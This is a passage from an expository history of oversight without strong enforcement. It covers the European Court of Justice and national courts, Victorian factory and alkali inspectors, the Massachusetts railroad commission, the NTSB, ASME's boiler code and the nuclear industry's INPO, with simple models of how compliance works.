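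The political scientist Karen Alter noticed that lower courts had more to gain than supreme courts from sending questions to Luxembourg. A lower court could use a reference to get around its superiors, whereas a supreme court that made one acquired a rival. Her theory therefore predicts that lower courts will refer questions eagerly and high courts will resist. Italy's Constitutional Court and France's Council of State were late to accept the supremacy of European law, which fits the theory well. The two founding cases fit it less well. The Tariefcommissie's rulings in Dutch customs cases were final, so it had no superior to get around, and the treaty obliged it to refer. The Milan court was at the bottom of the Italian system, but its ruling on so small a claim was also final.

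Costa's lawsuit is better evidence for the argument of Tommaso Pavone's *The Ghostwriters* (2022), which is based on research in Italy, France and Germany. Pavone argues that many national judges were too busy, too cautious or too unfamiliar with European law to make references unprompted. In his account, a small group of committed lawyers found clients, sometimes encouraged them to break a national law, and drafted the questions for judges to send. Stendardi did much of this. The two Milan judges faced the same customer, statute and duty to refer, but only one made a reference to the European Court, so the duty alone was not enough to produce one. However, *Costa* is one famous case, and it can't show how many ordinary references began the same way.

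None of these accounts fully explains why governments did not stop the process. Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast argued in the early 1990s that governments wanted a referee for the common market, and Carrubba and Gabel's account of international courts builds on this idea. The treaty could not anticipate every dispute about what counted as cheating, so even a government that sometimes lost had reason to keep a court that settled such disputes.

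The objections in *Van Gend* count against the referee theory, because three of the six governments told the Court that they had never agreed to this kind of enforcement. But a government may dislike a referee's methods and still prefer them to having no referee. Reversing the judgment would also have required all six governments to agree to amend the treaty. If each had a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance of unanimity would be 53%. With twelve members it falls to 28%, and with today's 27 it is 6%. Governments bargain with each other, so their decisions aren't independent, but the unanimity requirement gave the Court much more protection than a national court has against a parliamentary majority.

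The explanations are partly compatible because they concern different people. Lawyers such as Stendardi brought the cases, judges gained by deciding them, and governments found the market useful and the treaty hard to change. The evidence is weakest for the idea that doctrine alone persuaded judges. Italy's Constitutional Court had the European Court's full reasoning from 1964 but took twenty years to let ordinary judges act on it.

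### Does the Court bend to governments?

If governments can still punish the Court, its judges may avoid rulings that would provoke them. *Judicial Behavior under Political Constraints* (Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla, 2008) tested this on a new dataset of the Court's rulings from 1987 to 1997. Governments can send the Court written observations on a case, even when they are not parties to it. The paper used these observations to measure how many governments supported each side of a legal question, giving more weight to governments with more votes in the Council, where ministers pass European laws. It concluded that governments' preferences had a systematic and substantial effect on the rulings. It attributed this effect to the threat that a government would refuse to comply and the threat that governments together would override the Court with new law.

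This pattern could arise even if the judges ignored politics. Suppose the Court hears 100 questions and a government has the better legal argument on 50 of them. Other governments file supporting observations in 40 of these strong cases and 10 of the weak ones. The Court ignores the observations and rules for the government in 80% of strong cases and 20% of weak ones. The government then wins 34 of the 50 cases with support, or 68%, but only 16 of the 50 without it, or 32%. Researchers therefore need a separate measure of legal merit. They usually use the Advocate General's opinion, which is helpful but imperfect because Advocates General may also consider how governments will react.

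Alec Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell (2012) reanalysed the same data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They argued that the threat of override was not credible, because governments rarely opposed the Court in sufficient numbers, and that noncompliance strengthened the system, because each violation gave somebody a reason to sue. When governments did act against a ruling, they failed to change the Court's direction. After the Court ruled in *Barber* (1990) that men and women must receive equal treatment in workplace pensions, governments added a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty limiting claims for past years. The Court accepted the limit on benefits, but held in 1994 that it did not apply to the right to join a pension scheme.

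Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla defended their findings in a reply published alongside the critique. The scarcity of overrides does not settle the dispute, because the judges may usually have avoided rulings that would provoke one, although their ruling in *Barber* did.

Later research mostly supports the view that the Court defers to governments to a limited extent. Judges can't be sure how governments will respond to a ruling, so cautious judges look for signals, according to *Judicial Independence and Political Uncertainty* (Larsson and Naurin, 2016). The paper reports a strong correlation between governments' positions and the Court's rulings that legal merit did not fully explain. Larsson's *Minoritarian Activism* adds that the Court cites more precedent to persuade governments that resist. Governments are often divided between those that favour freer markets and those that favour more social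 protection, which gives the Court room to act, but when they unite they sometimes reverse its work. *Delegation, Compliance, and Judicial Decision Making in the Court of Justice* (Cheruvu and Krehbiel, 2022) argues that the Court keeps the cases with the greatest risk of defiance away from its small panels of judges.

### When the allies resist

A national court can make a European ruling hard to defy, but it can also help officials justify defying it. Alter and colleagues point out that officials can ignore an international court and still claim to respect the law if another authority offers a competing interpretation. A country's own constitutional court is the most convincing source of such an interpretation. *European Integration and National Courts*, which compared the positions of 34 top national courts, describes their acceptance of the supremacy of European law as qualified.

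Germany's Constitutional Court set the pattern in 1974. A German trading company had forfeited a deposit because it failed to export all the maize meal its licence covered, and it claimed that the European rule violated its constitutional rights. The court held that it could review European law against those rights *solange* ("as long as") the Community lacked a comparable catalogue of rights, but it found no violation in this case. In the following years the European Court developed its own protection of fundamental rights. In a second *Solange* ruling, in 1986, the German court said it would not use its power as long as that protection remained adequate. The German court had influenced the European Court without striking down any European rule, much as the European Court had claimed supremacy without striking down Italy's nationalisation.

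The German court first sent a reference to Luxembourg in 2014, when it questioned a European Central Bank plan to buy the bonds of struggling euro members. Conant writes in *Court of Justice of the European Union and Crisis in the EU* that the European Court "dodged a showdown". It upheld the plan but stated limits on such purchases, and the German court accepted the ruling in 2016.

In the next dispute over bond purchases, the German court went further and openly defied the European Court. On 5 May 2020 it ruled that the European Court had exceeded its powers in approving a different programme, because the European Court's review of whether the purchases were proportionate was "not comprehensible". It barred the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, from taking part after three months unless the European Central Bank showed that it had weighed the programme's economic effects. The European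 Central Bank released documents through the Bundesbank, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases never stopped. The order was almost as easy for the stronger side to satisfy as the European Court's own early rulings had been. The Commission opened proceedings against Germany in June 2021 but closed them that December, after the German government formally affirmed the primacy of European law.

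In October 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, which the government already controlled, ruled at the prime minister's request that parts of the EU treaties were incompatible with the Polish constitution. The government had also created a disciplinary chamber that could suspend judges. In November 2019 Paweł Juszczyszyn, a judge in Olsztyn, relied on a European Court ruling to question Poland's new way of selecting judges, and the chamber suspended him a few months later. The reference procedure depends on governments hesitating to defy their own courts, so it protects the European Court much less when a government can replace or punish national judges.

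By then the European Court could also impose fines. In October 2021 it ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day until it suspended the chamber's work. Poland refused, but the Commission deducted about €320 million from the EU funds it owed Poland. Parliament replaced the chamber in 2022, and Juszczyszyn returned to work. Marek Safjan, a Polish former judge of the European Court, said in Review of Democracy's *The Independence of the European Courts at Risk?* (2024) that the Court was increasingly acting as a true constitutional court. He credited what he called its federalist methods with defending judges' independence in some member states, but warned that growing right-wing populism could still endanger the Court.

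A government that accepted the European Court's authority took office in Warsaw in December 2023, but it could not easily remove the Tribunal's judges. In December 2025 the European Court held that the Tribunal had violated European law by rejecting its primacy, and that irregular appointments meant the Tribunal was not an independent court. At the start of 2026 the government was willing to comply, but President Karol Nawrocki could veto the legislation needed to reform Poland's courts.

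## Inspectors and investigators: access, knowledge and published reports

The European Court of Justice gained authority because national judges applied its rulings. Britain's first factory inspectors had much less help from the courts, because many of the magistrates who heard their cases owned mills. They relied instead on their right to enter the mills, what they learned there, and their reports to Parliament. Later inspectors and accident investigators worked in much the same way, by gaining access, learning more about the industry than outsiders knew, publishing their findings, and pressing the legislature to turn them into law.

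Access, knowledge and publication all raise *p* in the compliance rule, and a new law can raise *a*. The four bodies below began with very different powers.

| Body | Staff | Access | Direct penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| British factory inspectors, 1833 | 4 inspectors, 8 assistants | Any textile mill covered by the Act, while it was running | Prosecution, and until 1844 fines they could impose themselves |
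| Alkali Inspectorate, 1863 | 1 inspector, 4 sub-inspectors | Alkali works and their waste gases | Court action |
| Massachusetts railroad commission, 1869 | 3 commissioners | Railroads' reports and testimony | None |
| US National Transportation Safety Board, 1967 | 5 members, about 400 staff today | Accident sites, wreckage and records | None |

### The factory inspectors

Parliament's first attempt to protect factory children, the Act of 1802, relied on unpaid visitors appointed by local magistrates. Innes writes in *Origins of the Factory Acts* that these visitors rarely reported and that mill owners increasingly failed to register.

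The Factory Act of 1833 banned children under nine from most textile mills, limited those under thirteen to 48 hours a week and kept everyone under eighteen off night work. It also created four salaried inspectors. According to the extracts on The Victorian Web, they could enter a working mill "by day or by night" and make rules that bound everyone subject to the Act. They could also jail people for up to two months for refusing to pay a fine, according to the full text in Education in the UK's *Factories Act 1833*.

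The inspectors had stronger formal powers than most of the courts in earlier sections. But they had several thousand mills to cover and, as EBSCO's *Factory Act* notes, could not revisit many of them. They also owed their posts to political connections. One campaigner for shorter hours described three of them as "a briefless lawyer", "a broken down merchant" and "a poor aristocrat".

The fourth was Leonard Horner, a geologist and former linen merchant. *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration* (Cawood, 2020) reports that Horner inspected 596 mills within five weeks of taking over the Lancashire district in 1836. He also began prosecutions against 114 owners. One of his assistants seemed to be pocketing fines, and another later lost his post for taking money from mill owners. In August 1837 Horner forbade his assistants to accept any share of a penalty and told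 them to make this widely known.

The magistrates were a bigger obstacle. In June 1837 Horner prosecuted the Ashworths of Bolton, who were well regarded as employers and belonged to his social circle. The owners sat beside the magistrates in court. The magistrates dismissed three charges on technicalities and convicted on three others, imposing the minimum fine of 60 shillings, plus 51 shillings in costs. Cawood points out that an owner profited by paying such penalties and continuing to employ the children. When Horner prosecuted the firm again in 1840, he produced a letter in which Henry Ashworth admitted the offence. The magistrates acquitted the firm because it had not been "wilfully or grossly negligent", and fined the child's father instead.

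Horner took the problem to Parliament and the newspapers. The inspectors published their reports twice a year, with suggested changes to the law, and *The Times* regularly printed extracts. In *Inspectors of Factories*, an official report of January 1839, Horner lists eighteen towns and villages he had visited in the previous quarter, a number few politicians could match. In 1840 a parliamentary committee criticised the Lancashire magistrates and recommended barring mill owners from hearing factory cases.

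Horner then drafted the Factory Act of 1844, according to Cawood. It wrote into law many rules the inspectors had worked out in the previous decade. The text in vLex's *Factories Act 1844* required anyone who took over a factory to notify the inspectors' office within a month, and let the inspectors appoint the surgeons who certified children's ages. The inspectors lost their power to act as magistrates, a change they had partly sought themselves. Horner seems to have regretted it. In 1850 he demanded, without success, that the Home Secretary declare illegal a bench's refusal to convict.

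### Making violations easier to see

Much of the inspectors' technical work went into finding offences they could prove. Martin's *Leonard Horner* describes how Horner tried to judge children's ages from their height and teeth, because baptism certificates were unreliable and surgeons' opinions varied. He also listened to the workers, although one Home Secretary warned the inspectors against contact with campaigners for shorter hours. In 1849 inspectors found nothing wrong at a mill in Earby. After an anonymous tip from a worker that night, they learned that the owners had hidden under-age children in the latrines.

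Overwork in shifts was the hardest offence to prove. Owners sent children and young people in and out at different times, a practice known as false relays. If an inspector found a boy at work at seven in the evening, the owner could say that the boy had started late, and only the owner's records showed otherwise. In August 1849 the Home Secretary, George Grey, told Horner that it was "inexpedient" to prosecute owners over relays. Horner replied that relays defeated the main purpose of the law and asked whether he was to stop interfering with them. Grey then said that he did not intend to limit the inspectors' discretion.

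Parliament ended the practice in 1853 by requiring all protected workers in a factory to work within the same twelve hours, such as six to six. After that, the boy's presence at seven was itself an offence. This made a visit much more likely to expose a violation, though it left the fine unchanged.

Factory owners could also use Parliament. In 1836 the government introduced a bill to weaken the 1833 Act, and dropped it only after it passed a vote by a majority of two. In 1855 an association of factory owners petitioned for Horner's removal. The government kept him but reprimanded him for provoking the owners. The next year, according to the encyclopedia entry *Factory bill*, the association won an Act that reversed a court ruling and narrowed the duty to fence dangerous machinery.

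Some owners wanted regulation, which makes it harder to credit the inspectors alone. *Accounting and social conflict* (Toms and Shepherd, 2017) shows that cotton mills with different machinery and payment systems stood to lose different amounts from shorter hours. Reforming owners gave campaigners figures from their own businesses, so owners who opposed the law were not the only source of evidence on costs. Parliament therefore had expert knowledge from inside the industry when it passed the 1833 Act, before it had any inspectors, and could later draw on both.

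The effect on children is also uncertain. The Economic History Society's *Child labour in cotton factories during the Industrial Revolution* reports that textile factories still employed nearly 60,000 children under thirteen in 1851. The law limited most of these children's hours but did not ban their work, so the figure isn't evidence that the inspectors failed. But given how many children still worked, the later fall in child labour may owe little to inspection. *Child labour and industrialization* (You 2025) outlines the rival explanation that new technology and higher wages for men reduced child labour.

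### The Alkali Inspectorate

Alkali works turned salt into soda for makers of soap and glass. The process gave off muriatic acid gas, now called hydrogen chloride, which killed trees and crops for miles around. A farmer who sued had to show which works had done the damage, and that was nearly impossible in a town with several.

The Alkali Act of 1863 required every works to condense at least 95% of the acid gas "to the Satisfaction of the Inspector", as quoted by the chemical supplier Alliance Chemical. This changed what had to be proved, because an inspector could now test a works without tracing its gas to anybody's field. Grace's Guide's *Alkali Acts* lists a total staff of one inspector and four sub-inspectors.

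The first inspector was Robert Angus Smith, a Manchester chemist who had campaigned against the distortion of scientific evidence in pollution lawsuits, according to the Environmental Chemistry Group's *Robert Angus Smith and the pressure for wider and tighter pollution regulation*. He had to invent much of the inspectors' procedure. *Robert Angus Smith and the origins of the environmental chemist*, the group's review of a biography, credits his period with better sampling methods and better acid towers, in which water trickled down through the rising gas and absorbed the acid.

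Most works soon met the standard. They gave up little by complying, because the towers had existed since the 1830s and manufacturers increasingly found they could use the acid to make bleach. In the compliance rule, b was therefore small and shrinking. Parliament had approved the Act for only five years, but made it permanent in 1868.

A percentage limit had two weaknesses. First, the inspector had to know how much gas a works produced as well as how much escaped, and the Environmental Chemistry Group's *150th anniversary of the establishment of the Alkali Inspectorate* explains that the percentage was difficult to assess. Second, the lawful amount grew with the industry. A works that produced 200 tons of gas could release 10, and if it doubled its output it could release 20. An amendment in 1874 therefore set a limit that inspectors could check at the chimney, a fifth of a grain of acid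 per cubic foot of escaping air (about 0.46 grams per cubic metre). The new limit still let total pollution rise as the industry grew, and an owner could meet it by mixing in more air.

The law came to require the "best practicable means" of preventing the escape of gases that nobody could yet measure or remove as reliably. This let inspectors demand more as technology improved, without waiting for a new Act. But the inspector and the company usually settled in private what was practicable, which depended partly on what the company could afford. Outsiders therefore had no fixed number to check, such as the 95% rule provided.

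### Persuasion and prosecution

By 1888 the alkali inspectors were visiting 1,057 works and took only two of them to court, according to *Alkali manufactories*, a period article on HackerNoon. The courts fined one £20 and the other £50. A. M. Chance, a manufacturer quoted in the article, called inspection "a distinct benefit to, rather than a tax upon" the owners. Prosecutions may have been rare because nearly every works obeyed the law, or because the inspectors had stopped asking for anything the owners disliked.

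The sociologist W. G. Carson made the second charge against the factory inspectors. In a study of one English district in the 1960s, he found that inspectors had prosecuted only about 1.5% of the roughly 3,800 offences they recorded at 200 firms. Carson later traced this habit of rarely prosecuting to the inspectorate's first decades. The early inspectors found violations almost everywhere, often by respectable men whose help they needed. In Carson's account, they came to treat these violations as a normal part of business and prosecuted only owners who seemed to break the law deliberately. He called this the "conventionalization" of factory crime.

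The inspectors' own conduct supports this. Horner dined and sometimes stayed with manufacturers on his tours, and Martin finds that even he followed "an informal principle of minimal prosecution". James Stuart, the inspector for Scotland, went much further. He preferred informal "remonstrances", lobbied Home Secretaries to reduce penalties that his colleagues had won, and was often suspected of bribery. Court records from 1862–63 at The National Archives include a case against William Kirk of Burnley, who had employed two young people without surgeons' certificates. The penalty was £3, and the inspectors withdrew one summons on payment of costs "in consideration of the state of trade".

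Peter Bartrip and Paul Fenn replied that inspectors with few staff and small fines had good reason to prosecute rarely. Suppose, for example, that a warning takes an inspector one day and ends the violation 60% of the time, as long as owners fear prosecution. A prosecution takes four days and ends it 90% of the time. If inspectors never prosecute, owners lose their fear and warnings work only 20% of the time.

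| Use of 100 days | Violations ended |
|---|---|
| 25 prosecutions | 22.5 |
| 100 warnings, owners no longer afraid | 20 |
| 10 prosecutions and 60 warnings | 45 |

An inspector who rarely prosecutes can therefore achieve twice as much as one who always or never prosecutes. But Carson's inspectors might look much the same to an outsider, because both would give far more warnings than they brought cases. Only the owners would know whether they still took the warnings seriously.

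If a shortage of staff explained the leniency, inspectors should have become stricter when they had more time. Tucker (1988), in *Making The Workplace 'Safe' In Capitalism*, found that Ontario's factory inspectors also preferred persuasion in the nineteenth century, and that scarce resources do not fully explain why. This favours Carson's explanation, though Ontario's inspectors worked under a different law.

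Peacock also questioned the claim that magistrates were hostile, arguing in a 1984 article that most prosecutions from 1833 to 1855 succeeded. This is hard to reconcile with Horner's complaint in 1849 that magistrates had supported him in only one of seven cases, but those cases may have been unusual. Bartrip's *Success or failure?* (1985) and Nardinelli's *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts* (1985) responded to the article, and Peacock replied to them in *Factory Act Prosecutions* (1985). Historians still disagree about how impartially the courts applied the Acts.

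A high success rate is hard to interpret because inspectors choose which cases to bring. In 1894, according to Hansard, magistrates dismissed only 75 of 3,220 cases under the Factory Acts, or about 2%. By then magistrates may have fully accepted the law, or inspectors may have learned to avoid any case they could lose. Martin thinks Horner would have prosecuted more often if the law had contained fewer loopholes, which suggests that the loopholes forced him to pass over some cases.

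People still disagree about how far modern inspectorates should rely on prosecution. A submission to the Queensland Parliament (2018) quotes Britain's Robens inquiry of 1972, which found that inspectors valued the threat of prosecution and the bad local publicity it brought. But the inquiry thought that the long route from investigation to fine was "not a very effective way of producing an early remedy". Tombs and Whyte object to the assumption behind this approach that employers and workers share an interest in safety, and warn that it allows regulation to decay. In 1974, the campaign group Social Audit similarly attacked the Alkali Inspectorate's secrecy and reluctance to prosecute.

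Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a compromise in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), in which inspectors begin with persuasion and move to harsher measures each time a firm fails to cooperate. This works only if inspectors have harsher measures and sometimes use them, so an overseer with no penalties at all needs some other threat.

### The Massachusetts railroad commission

Massachusetts created its Board of Railroad Commissioners in 1869. The three commissioners could investigate the railroads, collect their annual returns and recommend changes to the companies and the legislature, but they could not set fares or issue binding orders. Charles Francis Adams Jr., a grandson and great-grandson of US presidents, served on the board for its first ten years and soon led it. He was already known for exposing the financial scandals of the Erie Railroad.

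Adams thought this lack of power suited the job. He described the board as "a sort of lens" that could focus scattered public opinion on one point. The historian Thomas McCraw titled his account of it *Adams and the Sunshine Commission*. The board investigated complaints, heard the company's side, and published a report giving its reasons. A railroad that ignored the report had to explain itself to its customers and to a legislature that could still pass a law. The threat of legislation was real because Massachusetts had reserved the right to regulate the companies when it granted their charters.

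In 1871 the board asked the railroads to cut freight rates, and several did. That August an express train ran into the back of a stationary local train at Revere, killing 29 people. The board investigated and met the railroads' managers to agree on safety measures. Many lines adopted better brakes and stronger carriage platforms, though the board could not have ordered them to. In 1876 the legislature gave the board power to prescribe uniform accounts and inspect the companies' books, which made its next investigations much harder to evade.

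Publicity sometimes helped the companies. When engineers on the Boston & Maine Railroad went on strike in February 1877, the board held a hearing and published a report that blamed the strikers. Public opinion turned against them, and the strike collapsed. The railroads had good reason to value a board whose reports could help them, so their cooperation does not prove that they feared it.

The legislature rejected the board's more ambitious proposal. Adams wanted the state to own a railroad line to compete with the private companies and hold down their rates. His method also worked poorly elsewhere. After leaving the board in 1879, he spent several years as an arbitrator for the large railroads that ran between the Midwest and the east coast. He had the same skill and reputation as before, and again had no power to enforce his decisions. But now he had no legislature behind him, each company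 could gain a great deal of traffic by secretly cutting its rates, and the rate wars continued.

By 1884 Adams was a director of the Union Pacific Railroad, and the biographical entry *Adams Jr., Charles Francis (1835-1915)* records that he became its president that year. Technology Liberation Front's *Big business vs regulation* (2008) quotes a letter he wrote that March in favour of a federal commission. Adams argued that whatever the bill said, "everything depends upon the men who, so to speak, are inside of it". Critics of regulation read this as a plan to capture the commission, but the remark also fairly described his former regulatory board, whose influence had depended on its members.

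Massachusetts eventually decided that publicity was not enough. In 1913 it passed a law that renamed the board, enlarged it and increased its powers (reprinted in Massachusetts Public Service Commission, 1914).

### The National Transportation Safety Board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) still works largely as Adams's board did. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It publishes the probable cause and recommends changes, but cannot fine anybody or make rules. Its investigators can enter an accident site, take wreckage for testing, examine records and compel testimony by subpoena.

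The board also depends on the companies it investigates. It invites the airline, the manufacturer, the unions and the regulator to contribute technical staff, an arrangement it calls the party system. These staff know the equipment far better than most outsiders, though each organization has an interest in the result. The board keeps the organizations' lawyers and insurers out of the investigation and writes the conclusions without the organizations. Federal law bars people from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide what they know.

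Congress placed the National Transportation Safety Board inside the new Department of Transportation in 1967. This was awkward because the board often had to criticise the department's regulators. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Ontario, and the pilots barely landed the plane. The board recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor. The aviation regulator let the manufacturer make voluntary repairs instead of ordering them, and in March 1974 the door of another DC-10 failed near Paris, killing 346 people. Congress made the board fully independent in a law that took effect in 1975. The law's stated reason was that no agency could investigate properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other.

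Another of the board's tools is the Secretary of Transportation's duty to answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days. The answer must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation. A refusal must include reasons, which the public can read. The department may still do nothing, but the public reply makes evasion easier to see, in Vanberg's terms. Airlines, manufacturers and state governments have no such duty, though the board also publishes a status for each recommendation it sends them.

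The board has long reported that recipients act acceptably on a little over 80% of its recommendations. This is impressive for a body that cannot enforce them but, like most compliance rates, it gives a request to revise a training manual the same weight as a request to rebuild a rail network's signals. The board also decides for itself whether a response is acceptable, and the rate does not show how long the response took.

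Some recommendations took decades to be adopted. In August 1969 two trains collided head-on at Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The board then recommended automatic systems that would stop a train if its driver missed a signal, and repeated the advice after many later accidents. Railroads objected to the expense, and regulators did not require the systems. In September 2008 a commuter train at Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. About a month later, Congress required the systems on much of the network. It later extended the 2015 deadline, and the railroads finished the work in December 2020.

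### Whether accidents did the work

The Chatsworth law raises doubt about the influence of all four bodies. Perhaps disasters cause the changes in the law, and inspectors' reports merely appear at the same time.

Disasters alone are not enough to bring about regulation, and they are not always necessary. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes how exploding boilers went on killing people while the state left boilers uninspected. No single catastrophe lay behind the 1844 Factory Act or the 1853 rule on working hours. Both dealt with problems that the inspectors had documented for years, including false relays, which an outsider would hardly have known about, let alone known how to prevent.

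The historian Oliver MacDonagh explained such laws by a kind of administrative momentum, an idea Arthur applies to factory regulation in a 2018 thesis. In this account, a scandal leads to a weak law, which creates inspectors. The inspectors discover why the law fails and ask for a better one, so government grows without anybody having planned it. This fits the factory inspectors well but Massachusetts less well, since the board's powers there stayed modest for decades. It also leaves out the owners, who got the law on fencing machinery weakened in 1856.

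The inspectors' conduct mattered most where the law gave them discretion. Horner and Stuart enforced the same Acts with the same powers, yet owners in Lancashire tried to get Horner dismissed, while owners in Scotland had little to fear from Stuart. The comparison is imperfect because their districts differed, but Stuart also worked to soften penalties outside his own.

The railway case suggests that the collision at Chatsworth determined when Congress acted, while the board's forty years of reports meant that it already had a specific remedy to order. The driver had been texting, so Congress might otherwise have settled for banning drivers from using mobile phones. The railroads had objected to the expense of the remedy, and they might still be objecting if the collision had not happened.

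Even a body with excellent access to information may not examine it until people die. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Within six weeks, the NTSB had used records the aviation regulator already held to identify 15,214 occasions since October 2021 on which a helicopter and an airliner had come close to each other near the airport. The board called for a ban on helicopters using part of their route near the airport while certain runways were in use, and the Transportation Secretary accepted the recommendation the same day.

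## Standards bodies: how voluntary rules become hard to refuse

Most standards bodies can't enter a factory or question anybody, and unlike the National Transportation Safety Board, they can't demand a company's records. They publish voluntary rules, but companies often treat these as compulsory because buyers, insurers, courts and legislatures have attached penalties to ignoring them.

### How a voluntary rule acquires penalties

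A buyer who doesn't want to test every boiler can choose to order only those that meet a published standard, and a maker that ignores the standard loses the sale. Insurers can charge more for equipment that doesn't meet the standard, or refuse to cover it.

American courts also generally let an injured person cite an industry standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Meeting the standard helps a company's defence but does not guarantee a win. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

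Finally, a legislature can copy the standard into law or pass a law that refers to it. In many states, breaking such a law is enough to show negligence. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use privately written standards where practical.

These penalties add up. Suppose a manufacturer saves $100,000 a year by ignoring a standard. It loses $40,000 in profit from buyers who insist on the standard, and its insurer charges it $25,000 more. There is also a 2% chance each year of an accident in which ignoring the standard would add $1 million to the damages, an expected loss of $20,000. The total is $85,000, so the manufacturer still ignores the standard. If the state then makes the standard legally binding, with a 20% chance of catching violators and a fine of $200,000, the expected loss rises to $125,000 and the manufacturer complies.

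Insurance can also make companies less careful, because somebody else pays for their accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) weighs this problem, called moral hazard, against insurers' efforts to reduce losses by inspecting customers, setting conditions and pricing each customer's risk. Insurers competing for business have sometimes charged too little for a risk, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, expects insurance to improve safety most where accidents would be catastrophic and the market gives companies too little reason to prevent them.

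### The American boiler code

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) was founded in 1880, and more than 2,000 boilers exploded in its first decade, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. Factory owners were running boilers harder, and the typical pressure rating rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890. Congress had regulated steamboat boilers, but ASME's *Engineering History* notes that no state had a legal code for boilers in the nineteenth century.

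Insurers did some of the work that states had left undone. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured and could refuse to cover dangerous ones. But an owner could go without insurance, and inspectors could miss a hidden flaw.

On 10 March 1905 an old backup boiler at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, exploded and shot up through three floors and the roof. The building collapsed and caught fire, killing 58 people and injuring 117. A manager at Hartford found no sign of carelessness and blamed a defect that was "impossible to discover", according to J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015). The boiler's steel plates overlapped at a riveted seam, where a crack could grow out of sight. More frequent inspections might therefore have made little difference,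 and preventing such explosions required a rule about how to build boilers.

Manufacturers objected to "needless government interference", but ASME helped overcome their resistance, and Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907. The law created a five-member Board of Boiler Rules, made up of the state's chief boiler inspector and representatives of boiler users, makers, insurers and operating engineers. The board issued its rules in 1908.

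Manufacturers soon had a reason to want a common standard. Ohio adopted similar rules in 1911, and other states and cities were writing their own, so a boiler legal in one state might be illegal in the next. Also in 1911, ASME's president, Edward Meier, proposed a single code. Invention & Technology notes that Meier was also president of a boiler company, and that a former member of the Massachusetts board chaired the code committee. ASME published the code, dated 1914, in 1915.

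The code had no legal force until states adopted it, but nearly all eventually did. In 1919 state inspectors founded a national board so that one state could accept boilers inspected in another. A manufacturer can stamp a boiler as meeting the code only after an independent inspector, often employed by an insurer, approves it. Federal rules also require many nuclear reactor parts to meet the code.

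Boiler explosions became much rarer, but the code was only part of the reason. Steel and welding also improved, and electric motors replaced many factory steam engines.

By the 1970s ASME's interpretation of its own code could ruin a company. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. A small rival, Hydrolevel, began selling one with a time delay. In 1971 a McDonnell & Miller executive who was vice-chairman of the relevant ASME subcommittee helped draft a question to the society about time delays. The subcommittee's chairman, who worked for Hartford, helped with the question and then prepared the reply, which suggested the delay was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used the reply against Hydrolevel, which later went out of business. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law because its volunteers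 had used its reputation to harm Hydrolevel.

Fire insurers gave similar power to Underwriters Laboratories. William Merrill, an electrical engineer who had inspected wiring at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, opened the laboratory in 1894 with money from insurers, who wanted to know which products caused the fires they paid for. The laboratory could not stop anybody from selling a dangerous lamp, but it could withhold its label, which insurers and local electrical inspectors came to look for. Many building codes and workplace rules now require electrical equipment to be approved by a recognised laboratory. Manufacturers pay for the tests, which gives a laboratory some reason to please them, but its label would lose value if approved products kept catching fire.

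### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident hurt every company with a reactor, because the public and politicians did not distinguish carefully between them. Later that year the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book by Joseph Rees, is about INPO.

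Companies in this position might want an overseer because each benefits when the others spend more on safety. Suppose an accident at any reactor would cost each of 25 companies $1 billion, and one company could spend $5 million a year to cut the yearly chance of an accident at its plant by 0.1 percentage points. That would save the company only $1 million a year on average, so it doesn't spend the money. But it would save the 25 companies $25 million a year between them, so the other 24 have good reason to press it to spend. No single company would spend more than $1 million a year to apply this pressure, but together they can pay an institute to do it.

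INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes how the inspections worked by then. About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people, including staff from other companies, visited each plant. They watched the operators handle simulated emergencies and compared the plant with standards that often went beyond federal rules. INPO then rated the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced safety margin) and told the company's chief executive the result in private.

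INPO also brought the chief executives together every year. One executive told Rees that INPO's president would show the whole room each company's latest rating, by name. Charles Francis Adams had relied on public opinion to press the Massachusetts railroads, whereas INPO relied on a few dozen people whose respect the executives wanted. Secrecy made it easier for staff to admit problems, but it also kept the public from checking INPO's work. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withhold INPO reports that a campaign group had requested.

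If a company ignores INPO's findings, INPO can take the matter to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend the company's membership. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member, but it warned that suspension would limit a company's ability to obtain insurance. Most of the companies belong to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that checks INPO's evaluations for problems that might make a plant uninsurable. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry about $1 billion of insurance for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged plant, so a company that lost its cover could lose the right to operate.

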